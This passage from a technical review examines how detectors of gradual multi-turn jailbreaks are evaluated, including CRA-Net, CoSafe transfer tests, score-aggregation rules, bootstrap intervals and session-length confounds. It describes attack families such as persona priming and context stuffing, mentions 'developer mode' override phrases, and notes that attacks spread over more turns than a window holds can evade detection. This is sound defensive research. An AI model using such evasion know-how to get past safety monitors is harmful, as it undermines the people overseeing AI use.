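Their main detector, CRA-Net, is a small neural network that reads a few measurements of each turn instead of the text. These include how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much it has disclosed about named people and organisations, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. Its training includes a penalty meant to stop it from relying on session length. On the 240 test sessions, CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.993, and CRA-Net DA, a variant with a further penalty for encoding which family a session belongs to, had 0.919. Given this split, those figures apply to new sessions made from familiar templates, so Mishra and colleagues ran two tests of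 what happens when the wording or the family changes.

### New wording

For the first test, they asked GPT-4o-mini for eight paraphrases of each of the 75 templates, which gave 675 strings including the originals. They generated 1,200 new sessions from these strings, with the same topics, lengths and labels, and repeated the procedure.

| Detector | Original sessions | Paraphrased sessions | Fragmentation, paraphrased | Conditioning, paraphrased | Aggregation, paraphrased |
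|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.417 | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| CRA-Net without the length penalty | 0.881 | 0.931 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.735 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole session | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Mishra and colleagues interpret CRA-Net's drop of 0.16 as the part of its score that came from memorising templates. Memorisation is a likely cause, but the drop is a poor measure of it. Without the length penalty, the same network did better on the paraphrased sessions, which memorisation of the old wording can't explain. Comparing totals can also miss changes within them, as with CRA-Net DA, whose total stayed the same while its AUROC on fragmentation rose from 0.534 to 0.735.

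The test is also less strict than it sounds, because training and test sessions can still share exact sentences. The script drew on the same 675 strings for every session. To test a detector on wording absent from its training data, an evaluator would have to reserve some of the paraphrases for the test set.

### A family missing from training

In the second test, Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on two of the original families and tested it on all 400 sessions of the third. The AUROC was 0.447 when the third family was fragmentation, 1.000 when it was conditioning and 0.000 when it was aggregation. The average, 0.48, is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although CRA-Net ranked harmful sessions above all benign ones on conditioning and below all of them on aggregation.

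An AUROC of zero means the benign session scored higher than the harmful one in all 40,000 pairs. CRA-Net's scores therefore separated the two classes of aggregation sessions completely, but in the wrong direction, which it had learned from the other families. When aggregation sessions were included in training, its AUROC on that family was 1.000. Reversing the scores would correct the ranking for aggregation but ruin it for conditioning, and an operator couldn't know to reverse them without labelled examples of the new family.

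According to Mishra and colleagues, the benign aggregation sessions appear to disclose more than the harmful ones because of the software that counts names. It recognises famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, who are the subjects of the benign sessions, more readily than the invented targets in the harmful sessions.

Their other results point to topic drift instead. On the ordinary test set, drift alone had an AUROC of 0.000 for aggregation, and a fixed weighted sum of drift, disclosure and refusals had 0.159. Removing disclosure from the sum lowered its AUROC to 0.000, while removing drift raised it to 0.678. Perhaps the benign sessions cover many parts of a famous person's life while the harmful ones stay close to their opening subject. A detector that treats drift as a sign of danger would then rank the benign sessions as more dangerous than the harmful ones.

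According to Mishra and colleagues, detection of conditioning carries over better because refusals decline in much the same way whatever the template. This family is also easy to detect, and even the fixed weighted sum had an AUROC of 1.000 on it in the ordinary test.

They then added two families to the paraphrased benchmark, for a total of 2,000 sessions. In persona priming, the user coaxes the model into playing an unrestricted character before asking for something harmful. In context stuffing, the user hides a harmful request among long harmless turns. The table gives AUROCs for each family when it was in the training data and when it was held out.

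| Test family | CRA-Net, family in training | CRA-Net, trained on two other families | CRA-Net, trained on four other families | CRA-Net DA, trained on four other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.905 | 0.161 | 0.339 | 0.259 |
| Conditioning | 0.998 | 0.914 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Aggregation | 0.971 | 0.076 | 0.418 | 0.511 |
| Persona priming | 0.864 | not tested | 0.745 | 0.705 |
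| Context stuffing | 0.974 | not tested | 0.636 | 0.762 |

CRA-Net's average on held-out families rose from 0.384 to 0.628 with four training families instead of two. Part of the rise comes from including two new families in the average that were easier than fragmentation and aggregation. On the original three families, the average rose to 0.586. The number of sessions available for training also doubled, from 800 to 1,600, so the gain may come partly from the extra data as well as from the greater variety.

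CRA-Net DA's average rose from 0.259 to 0.647, but only after Mishra and colleagues weakened its family penalty. With the penalty strength they had used for the standard three-family test, the average with five families was 0.465. They appear to have chosen the weaker setting by comparing results on the held-out families. If so, they used those families to tune the detector, and 0.647 is somewhat too high.

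The harm in these sessions is fairly easy to recognise from the text. A small version of Llama Guard 3, not trained on CRA-Bench, had an AUROC of 0.996 on the five-family test set. CRA-Net's failures on new families must therefore come from its measurements or from what it learned to do with them. Mishra and colleagues themselves don't recommend CRA-Net for unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### Transfer to human-written attacks

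Every session in CRA-Bench comes from a script, so Mishra and colleagues also assembled a test set called Human-CRA-Transfer. Its positives are 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe, which they describe as human-authored, and its negatives are 222 benign conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. All have three user turns. The CRA-Net models had trained only on paraphrased CRA-Bench sessions.

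| Detector | AUROC on Human-CRA-Transfer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 (small version) | 0.695 |
| Topic drift alone | 0.616 |
| Fixed weighted sum of the three measurements | 0.063 |

This test moves from one data source to another, as Fomin recommends. Llama Guard's score fell from 0.996 to 0.695, which shows how much a synthetic benchmark can miss. CRA-Net's ranking held up far better, but at the threshold carried over from the synthetic data it caught only 20.7% of the attacks.

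The test's weakness is that all the positives come from CoSafe and all the negatives from ShareGPT, so any difference between the corpora, such as the subjects people chose or the model that wrote the replies, is also a difference between the classes. CRA-Net trained on neither corpus, so it can't have learned in training that ShareGPT chats are benign. But one of its inputs is the length of each reply, and the test doesn't control for differences in reply length between the corpora.

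The last row of the table suggests that such differences are large. The fixed formula's AUROC of 0.063 becomes 0.937 if its scores are reversed, so the reversed scores would separate the two corpora slightly better than CRA-Net DA does. Because the formula was designed to rise with risk, its reversed scores are more likely to reflect some other difference between CoSafe and ShareGPT than to detect harm.

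Zhang and colleagues face a similar problem in one of their tests of Conf-Guard, where they combine human-written attacks from one corpus with WildChat conversations. The attack corpus contained only the users' messages, so they had a language model write the replies. If the WildChat conversations kept their original replies, a detector could partly tell the classes apart by the assistant's style.

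Using a different corpus of negatives would not solve this, and Sheta and colleagues found that it can change the result substantially. A cleaner transfer test would draw both classes from one source. For example, the people who wrote the attacks could also hold harmless three-turn conversations on similar subjects with the same model.

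## Turning scores for single turns into one AUROC over sessions

Running the detector on the held-out sessions gives the evaluator a score for every turn. A session AUROC requires one score per session, so the evaluator must choose a rule for combining the turn scores. The table applies seven rules to the same turn scores from the six example sessions.

| Rule | P1 | P2 | P3 | N1 | N2 | N3 | Session AUROC |
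|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8/9 |
| Last score | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Mean score | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Highest mean of three consecutive scores | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Sum of scores | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 6/9 |
| Highest CUSUM (explained below) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.5/9 |
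| Number of turns | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4/9 |

The AUROC ranges from 4/9, slightly worse than guessing, to a perfect 1. Six sessions are far too few to show which rule is best, but they show how each can go wrong.

### What each rule suits

The maximum suits harm that shows clearly at one point, such as a single adversarial request in an otherwise ordinary conversation. It can run online, meaning during the session, because the highest score so far is always known. Its weakness is that one stray high score can make a harmless session look harmful. N2 peaks at 0.6 before its scores fall, and that peak keeps the detector from reaching a perfect AUROC. Longer sessions have more chances of a stray peak.

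Using the last score as the session's score suits harm that builds towards a final request. In the example, each score covers all the turns so far, so the last score is the same as the score from reading the whole transcript once. If the detector scored each turn alone, the last score would cover only the final exchange. Either way, the result depends on where the session ends. If the user in P2 had thanked the model after asking about the empty stretch, and the score had dropped to 0.3, the AUROC would have fallen from 1 to 8/9. This rule therefore has an advantage on datasets that end every attack at its harmful reply, as MTID does.

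An agent's final answer may look harmless even when an earlier action in the run caused harm. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that limiting the risk visible in the final answer does not limit the risk of the whole run, unless the final-answer score also captures earlier failures.

The mean works well when harm is spread evenly over a session, and it smooths out stray peaks such as the one in N2. But harmless turns dilute it. Ten opening turns of small talk, each scoring 0.1, would lower P1's mean from 0.50 to 0.19, below the means of two of the benign sessions. Sheta and colleagues also use dilution to explain why single turns worked better than longer windows on human-written attacks in their GradSafe test.

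A moving average limits the dilution by covering only recent turns, so it suits a burst of suspicious turns anywhere in a session. It can run online, but Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepContext* that an attacker can defeat a fixed window by spreading the attack over more turns than the window holds. An exponentially weighted average lets old scores fade gradually. After each step it becomes α times the new score plus (1 − α) times the previous average. *TrajGuard* (2026) uses this rule within a single reply, updating the average as the model generates each token (a word or part of a word).

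The sum suits harm that accumulates in small amounts, and it too can run online. However, the scores of harmless turns also add up. No turn in N3 scores above 0.4, but its eight turns give it the highest sum of all six sessions.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, corrects for this by subtracting a typical benign score k from each turn's score sₜ. The running value starts at zero and is updated after each turn as gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k). It should stay near zero in a harmless session and climb in a slow attack. SafeDream, by Yan and colleagues, uses a version that converts each score to log-odds before subtracting the benign average.

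In the table, k is 0.2, the median of the 15 benign turn scores. N3 still reaches 0.7, tying with P3, because many of its scores are slightly above 0.2. With k = 0.25 the AUROC would be 1, and with k = 0.3 it would be 8.5/9 again because P3 would tie with N2. An evaluator who tried all three values on the test sessions and reported the best result would overstate the detector's performance. Evaluators should choose the rule and its settings using separate development sessions.

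### Session scores and live alarms

A detector that reviews finished logs can use any of these rules. With live alarms, the operator compares a running value with the threshold after every turn. A session raises an alarm if its *highest* running value reaches the threshold, so the AUROC should use that value.

This makes no difference to the maximum, the three-turn average, the sum or the highest CUSUM. With the last-score rule, the running value is the current score, so its highest value is the maximum, and the AUROC for live alarms falls from 1 to 8/9. The mean's AUROC also falls to 8/9, because N2's running mean reaches 0.37 at its third turn, while P3's never exceeds 0.32. The perfect AUROCs of the last score and the mean in the table depend on waiting until N2's scores have fallen, by which time a live detector would already have interrupted the session.

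### Accumulating weak scores

*Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) compared several rules for combining the same fixed scores from a prompt-injection detector into one score per session. On nine attack sessions and 40 benign ones, the AUROC was 0.828 with the maximum and 0.858 with CUSUM. It was only 0.657 with the share of events at or above the alarm threshold, partly because that rule left 125 of the 360 attack-benign pairs tied. The 95% interval for CUSUM's advantage over the maximum ran from −0.033 to 0.100, so neither was clearly better. This is unsurprising, since the attacks contained individual events that already scored high.

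To test slower attacks, Corll inserted four harmful instructions into each of several agent runs, using only instructions that scored below the alarm threshold of 0.50. As a control, Corll made the same number of harmless insertions in benign runs. In runs where the agent worked with code repositories, the harmful insertions tended to raise CUSUM more than the harmless ones. The size of the increase in CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.417 for the increase in the maximum.

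In runs with other file and download actions, the AUROC for the CUSUM increase was only 0.167. The detector scored most of the harmful instructions at about 0.42, close to the harmless ones and slightly below k, so they added nothing to the total. Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a difference in turn scores but cannot create one. The experiments are tiny, with four attacks against six benign runs in the first and three against six in the second, but the conclusion also follows from the formula, because CUSUM stays at zero over any number of turns if no score exceeds k.

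A second paper by the same author proposes a formula for filters that cannot afford to call a language model. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, scores each message by matching it against lists of suspicious phrases, such as attempts to switch the model into "developer mode". Each category of phrase has a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and a message that matches nothing scores 0. The session score is

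peak + 0.45 × (share of turns that match) + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1) + bonuses,

capped at 1. The category term cannot go below zero. The bonuses are 0.2 for scores that rise over three or more turns and 0.7 for sending nearly the same message repeatedly. The filter blocks a session at 0.7.

Corll argues for the formula on the grounds that a weighted average can't exceed the highest turn score. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 however many turns there are, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. The new formula gives four such turns 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95.

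The ceiling is real, but it is a problem only because the threshold is fixed. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, and an operator could lower the threshold for an average. The average can also tell a persistent attack from one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation, although Corll writes that it cannot. With Corll's weights, which rise from 1 on the first turn to 2 on the last, the scores 0, 0, 0, 0.5 average about 0.17, while four turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5. The maximum, by contrast, is 0.5 for both conversations.

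The persistence term is an average, the share of turns that match, so it doesn't distinguish four matches in four turns from twenty in twenty either. It also relies on ordinary turns scoring exactly zero. A detector that outputs probabilities would give nearly every turn a score above zero, so every session would receive the same 0.45.

On 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Most of the attacks consist of sentences that Corll extracted from an existing dataset using the filter's own phrase categories, so the recall is probably higher than it would be for independently written attacks. The filter caught nothing on two other datasets, one of gradual attacks and one of social engineering. Those attacks contain none of the listed phrases, so the formula had no turn scores to accumulate.

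### Scoring the whole conversation or each turn

A detector can also read the whole transcript and give it one score, instead of combining scores for single turns. This suits harm that depends on how turns fit together, as in the conversation about the runner. To run during a session, the detector must reread the growing transcript after every turn, which takes a lot of compute when the session is long. A detector with a short input limit may also miss part of the conversation.

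In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared whole-conversation scoring with turn-by-turn scoring on 2,400 conversations. In turn-by-turn scoring, a conversation counted as malicious if any turn did, which is the maximum rule at a fixed threshold. Their own detector, BAGEL, averages the outputs of several small classifiers, each trained on a different dataset of single prompts. They reported F1. The table also gives balanced accuracy, calculated from their published error rates as the average of the true-positive rate and the share of benign conversations not flagged.

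| Detector | F1, whole conversation | F1, turn by turn | Balanced accuracy, whole conversation | Balanced accuracy, turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | 0.704 | 0.664 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| BAGEL, five classifiers | 0.660 | 0.648 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.192 | 0.375 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ShieldGemma, a safety classifier | 0.258 | 0.312 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Whole-conversation scoring gives a higher F1 for BAGEL, and turn-by-turn scoring gives a higher F1 for the other two. But the gain for OpenAI's detector comes entirely from flagging more conversations. Its true-positive rate rose from 11.4% to 29.1%, and its false-positive rate rose by the same amount, from 6.2% to 23.9%. The error rates imply that about 48% of the conversations were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.65, almost as high as BAGEL with five classifiers.

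Each result is for a single threshold, so the comparison cannot show which method ranks conversations better. A session AUROC for each method would have shown this. BAGEL can also process only 512 tokens at a time, so it processed only part of some longer conversations, which may have put whole-conversation scoring at a disadvantage.

### Learning how to combine turns

A learned sequence model replaces the fixed rule with one fitted to labelled sessions. It can pick up patterns that no average captures, such as a user returning to a previously refused request. It suits mixed kinds of harm if the training data contain them, but it may also learn features specific to that data.

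In the detector of Hu and colleagues, a language encoder summarizes each message, reading at most 256 tokens. A second network then relates the summaries to one another and can also use individual words from any message. On the benchmark of 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 of 0.939, compared with 0.869 for Claude Opus 4.7, the next best system tested. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that read only the last four messages detected 36.2% of the jailbreaks. Llama differs from the detector in both model and amount of context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading more messages.

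The full detector's advantage over the version that averages message representations, described earlier, is better evidence for learned combination because both used the same type of encoder. Removing the second network's ability to look back at individual words raised the false-positive rate from 2.82% to 5.08%, and removing its comparison between message summaries lowered recall from 92.06% to 78.30%.

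Hu and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.66% on conversations that had already reached their last user message, which does not show how well the detector ranks unfinished conversations. The network lets each message's representation depend on later messages, so a live version would have to process the conversation again after every turn. The detector keeps only the most recent 24 messages, about twelve turns, and would miss anything important before that.

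DeepContext is designed to run live. Its recurrent network updates a summary of the conversation with each new user message instead of rereading the history. The final classifier also receives the current message directly, so that an openly harmful request doesn't get lost in the summary. Albrethsen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.84 on 210 jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations, against 0.67 for the best open-weight guardrails they tested. They also report that DeepContext takes less than 20 milliseconds to process each turn. However, the jailbreaks had a median of seven turns and the benign conversations a median of four. A recurrent network can easily learn to count turns, so the F1 may partly reflect this difference in length.

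### Sessions, pooled turns and fixed prefixes

Some evaluators skip the combining step and compute an AUROC over all the turns pooled. Across the six sessions, 13 turns come from harmful sessions and 15 from benign ones, which makes 195 pairs. If every turn has the label of its session, the AUROC is 132/195, or 0.68. If only turns from the onset onwards count as harmful, the AUROC is 135/147, or 0.92. Both differ from the session AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89, under the maximum rule, and neither estimates how often a harmful session outranks a benign one.

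Long sessions count more in a pooled AUROC. N3 supplies eight of the 15 benign turns, so it is in more than half of the pairs when each turn takes its session's label, but in only a third of the session pairs. *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* (Miao, 2014) handles groups of unequal size by drawing one observation at random from each. Repeatedly drawing one turn per session and averaging the results would give every session equal weight, but the AUROC would still describe single turns.

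A pooled AUROC can be useful for checking a detector that assesses turns one by one, but it is misleading when read as a session AUROC or compared directly with one. In Corll's experiment with the nine attack sessions, the AUROC over pooled events was 0.766 and CUSUM's session AUROC was 0.858. Part of that 0.092 difference comes from evaluating sessions instead of individual events. Taking each session's maximum score, with no accumulation, already gives 0.828.

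A much larger example comes from medicine, where the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, software used in many US hospitals, scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 with one result per stay. It was between 0.72 and 0.83 when every prediction was counted separately and labelled by whether the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, and between 0.75 and 0.86 when only predictions within four hours of sepsis counted as positive. As in the six example sessions, labelling early scores as positive lowers the AUROC, because signs of trouble may not yet exist.

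An AUROC at a fixed prefix compares sessions after the same number of turns. After turn 2 in the example, the harmful sessions have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the benign ones 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the AUROC is 6.5/9, or 0.72. This measures how well the detector ranks sessions early on. The AUROC falls to 3.5/6, or 0.58, after turn 3 and rises to 1 after turn 4. These changes are partly due to sessions ending. N1 ends after turn 2 and P1 after turn 3, so each AUROC covers a different set of sessions. An evaluator who reports AUROC by turn should also give the number of sessions remaining at each turn.

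In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same sepsis software in a similar way. For each hour, they tested whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, then averaged the hourly AUROCs. The average was 0.62, compared with an AUROC of 0.86 when they used only the highest score from each stay.

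They argue that the 0.86 is too high because of how they chose the maxima. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score in the whole stay. The equivalent mistake with conversations would be taking the maximum around the onset turn in harmful sessions and over all turns in benign ones. The same rule has to apply to both classes, since a session's class isn't known when a detector runs live.

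### Confidence intervals

An AUROC from a limited test set needs a confidence interval, which evaluators usually compute with the bootstrap. The evaluator draws sessions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set, and computes the AUROC on that sample. The evaluator repeats this a thousand times or more and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

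The 95% interval for the six sessions under the maximum rule can be calculated exactly if each resample contains three harmful and three benign sessions. The only pair in the wrong order is P3 and N2, so a resample has an AUROC below 1 only if it includes both, which happens about half the time. The interval runs from 5/9 (0.56) to 1, so an AUROC of 0.89 from six sessions is compatible with a nearly useless detector.

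Resampling turns instead of sessions would treat the 28 turns as independent and make a pooled AUROC look far more precise than it is. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered ROC Curve Data* (Obuchowski, 1997) is the primary source on this problem in medical tests, where one patient can supply several results. Its simulations confirmed that significance tests assuming independence give too many false positives when results from the same patient are correlated. Obuchowski's method calculates the uncertainty from differences between patients, without resampling.

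*ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, a guide to software for this method, reproduces an example with 65 arteries from 36 patients. The AUROC is 0.984, with a 95% interval from 0.963 to 1.005. The upper limit exceeds 1, the highest possible AUROC, because the method assumes a symmetrical, bell-shaped error, which is a poor approximation when the AUROC is close to 1.

Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, compared a bootstrap that draws individual results with one that draws whole subjects, each with all their results. They simulated 100 subjects with six test results each and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true AUROC. When subjects differed substantially and all of a subject's results had the same label, as turns do when they inherit a session's label, drawing individual results gave intervals that contained the true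 value only 55% to 75% of the time. Drawing whole subjects raised this to about 94%. When subjects hardly differed, both methods worked.

Sessions can also be too closely related to count as independent. In MTID, 20 sessions come from each request, so the evaluator should resample requests and keep all 20 sessions from each one together. Mishra and colleagues resampled the sessions in CRA-Bench 1,000 times. This keeps each session's turns together, but the sessions share a small number of templates, so the resulting intervals are probably too narrow for any claim about new wording. In Corll's example, four models attempt the same three tasks, which gives twelve runs but only three independent tasks. Running more models would not add independent tasks.

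To compare two rules or detectors, the evaluator should apply both to the same resampled sessions and compute an interval for the difference in AUROC. Separate intervals for the two AUROCs can overlap even when one is consistently higher.

The bootstrap fails when the observed AUROC is exactly 1. Every harmful session then outranks every benign one in every resample, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. For the last-score rule, this interval would make the detector seem free of errors on the evidence of only six sessions.

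## How session length alone can produce a high AUROC

When a session's score is the maximum or the sum of its turn scores, a longer session tends to score higher whatever its turns contain. If the harmful sessions in a test set are longer than the benign ones, a detector that scores sessions this way will rank them higher for that reason alone. This difference in length is called a *length confound* because it lets the score separate harmful from benign sessions without measuring risk. It can be large enough to produce an almost perfect AUROC.

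### What random scores achieve

Suppose a detector ignores the text and gives each turn a random score, always drawn from the same distribution. Every positive session has a turns and every negative session has b. Under the maximum rule, the positive session outranks the negative one if the highest of all a + b scores belongs to it. Each score is equally likely to be the highest, and a of them belong to the positive session, so

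AUROC = a / (a + b).

The random detector has an AUROC of 0.75 when harmful sessions have three turns and benign ones have one, and 0.8 when they have eight and two. If the lengths vary, the expected AUROC is the average of a / (a + b) over all pairs of a harmful session with a turns and a benign session with b turns. In the running example, the harmful sessions have 3, 4 and 6 turns and the benign ones have 2, 5 and 8. The average is 0.49, so session length alone gives a detector no advantage on that data set.

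The formula assumes that the scores within a session are independent. Real detectors often give neighbouring turns similar scores, especially when each score covers the whole prefix, so an extra turn raises the chance of a high score by less than it would if the scores were independent. The AUROC due to length then usually lies between 0.5 and a / (a + b).

Other ways of combining turn scores respond to length differently. These are the expected AUROCs when the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1:

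| Rule | 3 turns against 1 | 8 turns against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Sum of scores | 0.958 | 0.9997 |
| Mean score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Last score | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The sum is by far the most affected by session length, because the sum of two random scores almost never exceeds the sum of eight. The mean and the last score avoid this problem only under certain conditions. If most scores are near zero and a few are high, as in an exponential distribution, the mean of three scores exceeds a single score 58% of the time. If an alarm can fire after any turn, the last-score rule becomes the maximum rule, and the mean rule becomes the highest running mean. The highest running mean has an AUROC of 0.61 when sessions with three uniformly distributed scores are compared with sessions with one.

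Length can also distort the AUROC of a detector that does measure risk. Suppose each benign turn's score is one random draw, and each harmful turn's score is the higher of two draws from the same distribution. A single harmful turn then outranks a single benign turn two times in three. If harmful sessions have a turns and benign sessions have b, the session AUROC under the maximum rule is 2a / (2a + b), which is 0.67 when the lengths are equal. The same detector has an AUROC of 0.89 when harmful sessions have eight turns and benign ones have two, and 0.33 when those lengths are swapped.

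### Length without a turn count

A detector can still depend on session length when turn count is not one of its inputs, because many other measurements grow with the number of turns. Some detectors represent each message as a point in space and measure the length of the path through those points. Each new turn adds a distance that cannot be negative, so the path never gets shorter. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) removed turn count from a classifier of attack outcomes, but the AUROC stayed at 0.991 because the classifier relied on path length instead.

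The same applies to anything a detector counts or accumulates, such as the number of names mentioned so far or the number of kinds of suspicious phrase matched. It also applies to the greatest distance of any message from the opening one, since a longer conversation has more messages that could be far from the first.

Learned detectors can use length too. Mishra and colleagues' CRA-Net takes the position of the current turn as one of its eight inputs. Position cannot separate the classes in CRA-Bench, but the network could use it as a shortcut on a data set with unequal session lengths.

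### Where the differences come from

Automated attacks usually stop when they succeed, but can continue to the turn limit if they keep failing. Sheta and colleagues allowed their Crescendo attacks up to ten turns, but the 149 successful ones averaged 3.13 turns and none had more than seven. Suppose an evaluator used three-turn successes as positives and ten-turn failures as negatives. A detector that scored every turn at random and gave each session its highest turn score would have an AUROC of 3/13, or 0.23. A useful detector could therefore have an AUROC below 0.5 on this test.

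Researchers who write attacks to a plan often fix the number of turns or keep it within a narrow range. In *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) split harmful questions by hand into an average of 2.43 harmless-looking parts, with a maximum of four. These attacks would be shorter than many ordinary conversations. If both classes have the same fixed length, as in CRA-Bench, a detector can't use length to separate them, but benign sessions often come from a different source and may differ in length.

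Sessions from different corpora rarely have the same lengths. In Hu and colleagues' training data, one kind of attack moves from a harmless subject to a harmful one over 6 to 34 turns, while another consists of short conversations. The benign sessions come from four public chat collections and a set of hard negatives, some chosen because they are long. In a mixture like this, greater length could indicate one kind of attack and shorter length another, and the overall AUROC would not reveal either effect.

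Sheta and colleagues avoided most of this problem by matching their WildChat sample to the lengths of the human-written attacks. Any evaluation that combines these two corpora, as Zhang and colleagues also do, needs a similar step. Sheta and colleagues did not match the lengths of their synthetic chats, most of which had two turns. Random scores would give an AUROC of 5/7, or 0.71, for a five-turn attack against a two-turn chat. The detector reached 0.98 on that test, so the effect of length under the maximum rule can explain only part of its result.

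Existing filters can also change session lengths. Mishra and colleagues note that production systems often end a session after repeated policy violations. In logs from such a system, the harmful sessions that the filter caught are cut short, while those it missed run to their natural end. A new detector trained and tested on these logs may learn to treat short sessions as harmful. If the operator then removes the old filter, harmful sessions will no longer be cut short.

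Finally, the labels may depend on session length. Hu and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak if any reply contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. Under such a rule, each additional reply gives the judge another chance to mislabel the session. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, independently of one another, it would mislabel about 10% of harmless five-turn sessions and 33% of harmless twenty-turn sessions. A detector that gave long sessions high scores would then match these wrong labels.

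*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes the same problem in research on whether a language model's confidence predicts correct answers. If the grader's errors depend on answer length, a confidence score related to length gets credit for predicting those errors. Althoubi therefore graded answers by exact match, which has no such bias. There is no equivalent of exact match for labelling sessions as harmful, so an evaluator has to check a sample of long and short sessions by hand.

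### The CoSafe case

The clearest published example comes from a dataset that was not designed for testing detectors. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models answer harmful questions more readily when the question refers to its subject indirectly. In one example, the user asks for insults aimed at "a person with this condition" after an earlier turn has named the condition. Yu and colleagues took 100 attack prompts from each of 14 categories of harm and had GPT-4 expand each into a dialogue ending with the harmful question. All 1,400 dialogues have three turns. The fixed length caused no problem in their study because they were comparing models' answers and needed no harmless sessions.

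Mishra and colleagues used a public collection of 1,800 conversations derived from this dataset. They labelled 750 gradual attacks, each with three user turns, as positive and 1,050 single-turn sessions as negative. Many of the negatives are direct attacks.

| Session score | AUROC on CoSafe |
|---|---|
| Number of turns | 1.0000 |
| Topic drift alone | 1.0000 |
| Weighted sum of drift, disclosure and refusal trend | 0.9999 |
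| The same sum without drift | 0.7924 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole session | 0.6591 |

Only disclosure can contribute to the weighted sum in a one-turn session, which casts doubt on the sum's apparent excellence as a detector. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the opening of the session and its current state. These are the same after one turn, so drift is zero. The refusal trend is a slope, which needs at least two turns.

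As expected, the negative sessions have an average score of 0.000 and a maximum of 0.018, while the positive sessions average 0.152. Almost any three-turn conversation that moved on from its first message, even one about gardening, would have scored higher than the negatives. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.018 to catch 90% of the attacks. When they applied it to 120 ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, the detector flagged all of them.

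Without drift, the AUROC falls to 0.79. If each session is scored by its highest-scoring turn, random scores would give an AUROC of 0.75 when harmful sessions have three turns and benign sessions have one, so the remaining measurements may contribute very little.

GPT-4o-mini has the lowest AUROC in the table, although it separated the classes perfectly on CRA-Bench. This is probably because it was judging harm, and so gave high scores to the direct attacks among the negatives. An evaluator who chose a detector by its CoSafe AUROC would have picked one that counts turns over one that reads the conversation.

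No analysis of the CoSafe sessions alone can separate the effects of length and harm, because they include no one-turn positives and no three-turn negatives. Mishra and colleagues kept the 750 attacks and replaced the negatives with 132 benign ShareGPT conversations that also had three user turns. Counting turns gives an AUROC of 0.5 on this new set. The weighted sum's AUROC fell to 0.083, which means a benign conversation outranked an attack more than nine times in ten. A threshold that caught 90% of the attacks would also flag 97.7% of the benign conversations.

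Mishra and colleagues attribute the reversal to drift, which responds to changes of subject rather than to harm. This is consistent with how Yu and colleagues built the attacks, because the last question in each dialogue has to refer to something mentioned earlier, which keeps the dialogue on one subject. A real user, by contrast, may ask for a recipe and then for help with a spreadsheet.

But drift can't be the whole explanation. In Human-CRA-Transfer, their larger test with ShareGPT conversations, the weighted sum also ranked nearly everything backwards, yet drift alone tended to rank the attacks above the benign conversations. Something else in the sum must have reversed the order, plausibly disclosure. Mishra and colleagues say elsewhere that disclosure dominates the weighted sum on long benign conversations, where the software finds many names. They do not report an AUROC for disclosure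 alone on either set of ShareGPT conversations, which would show whether it was the cause.

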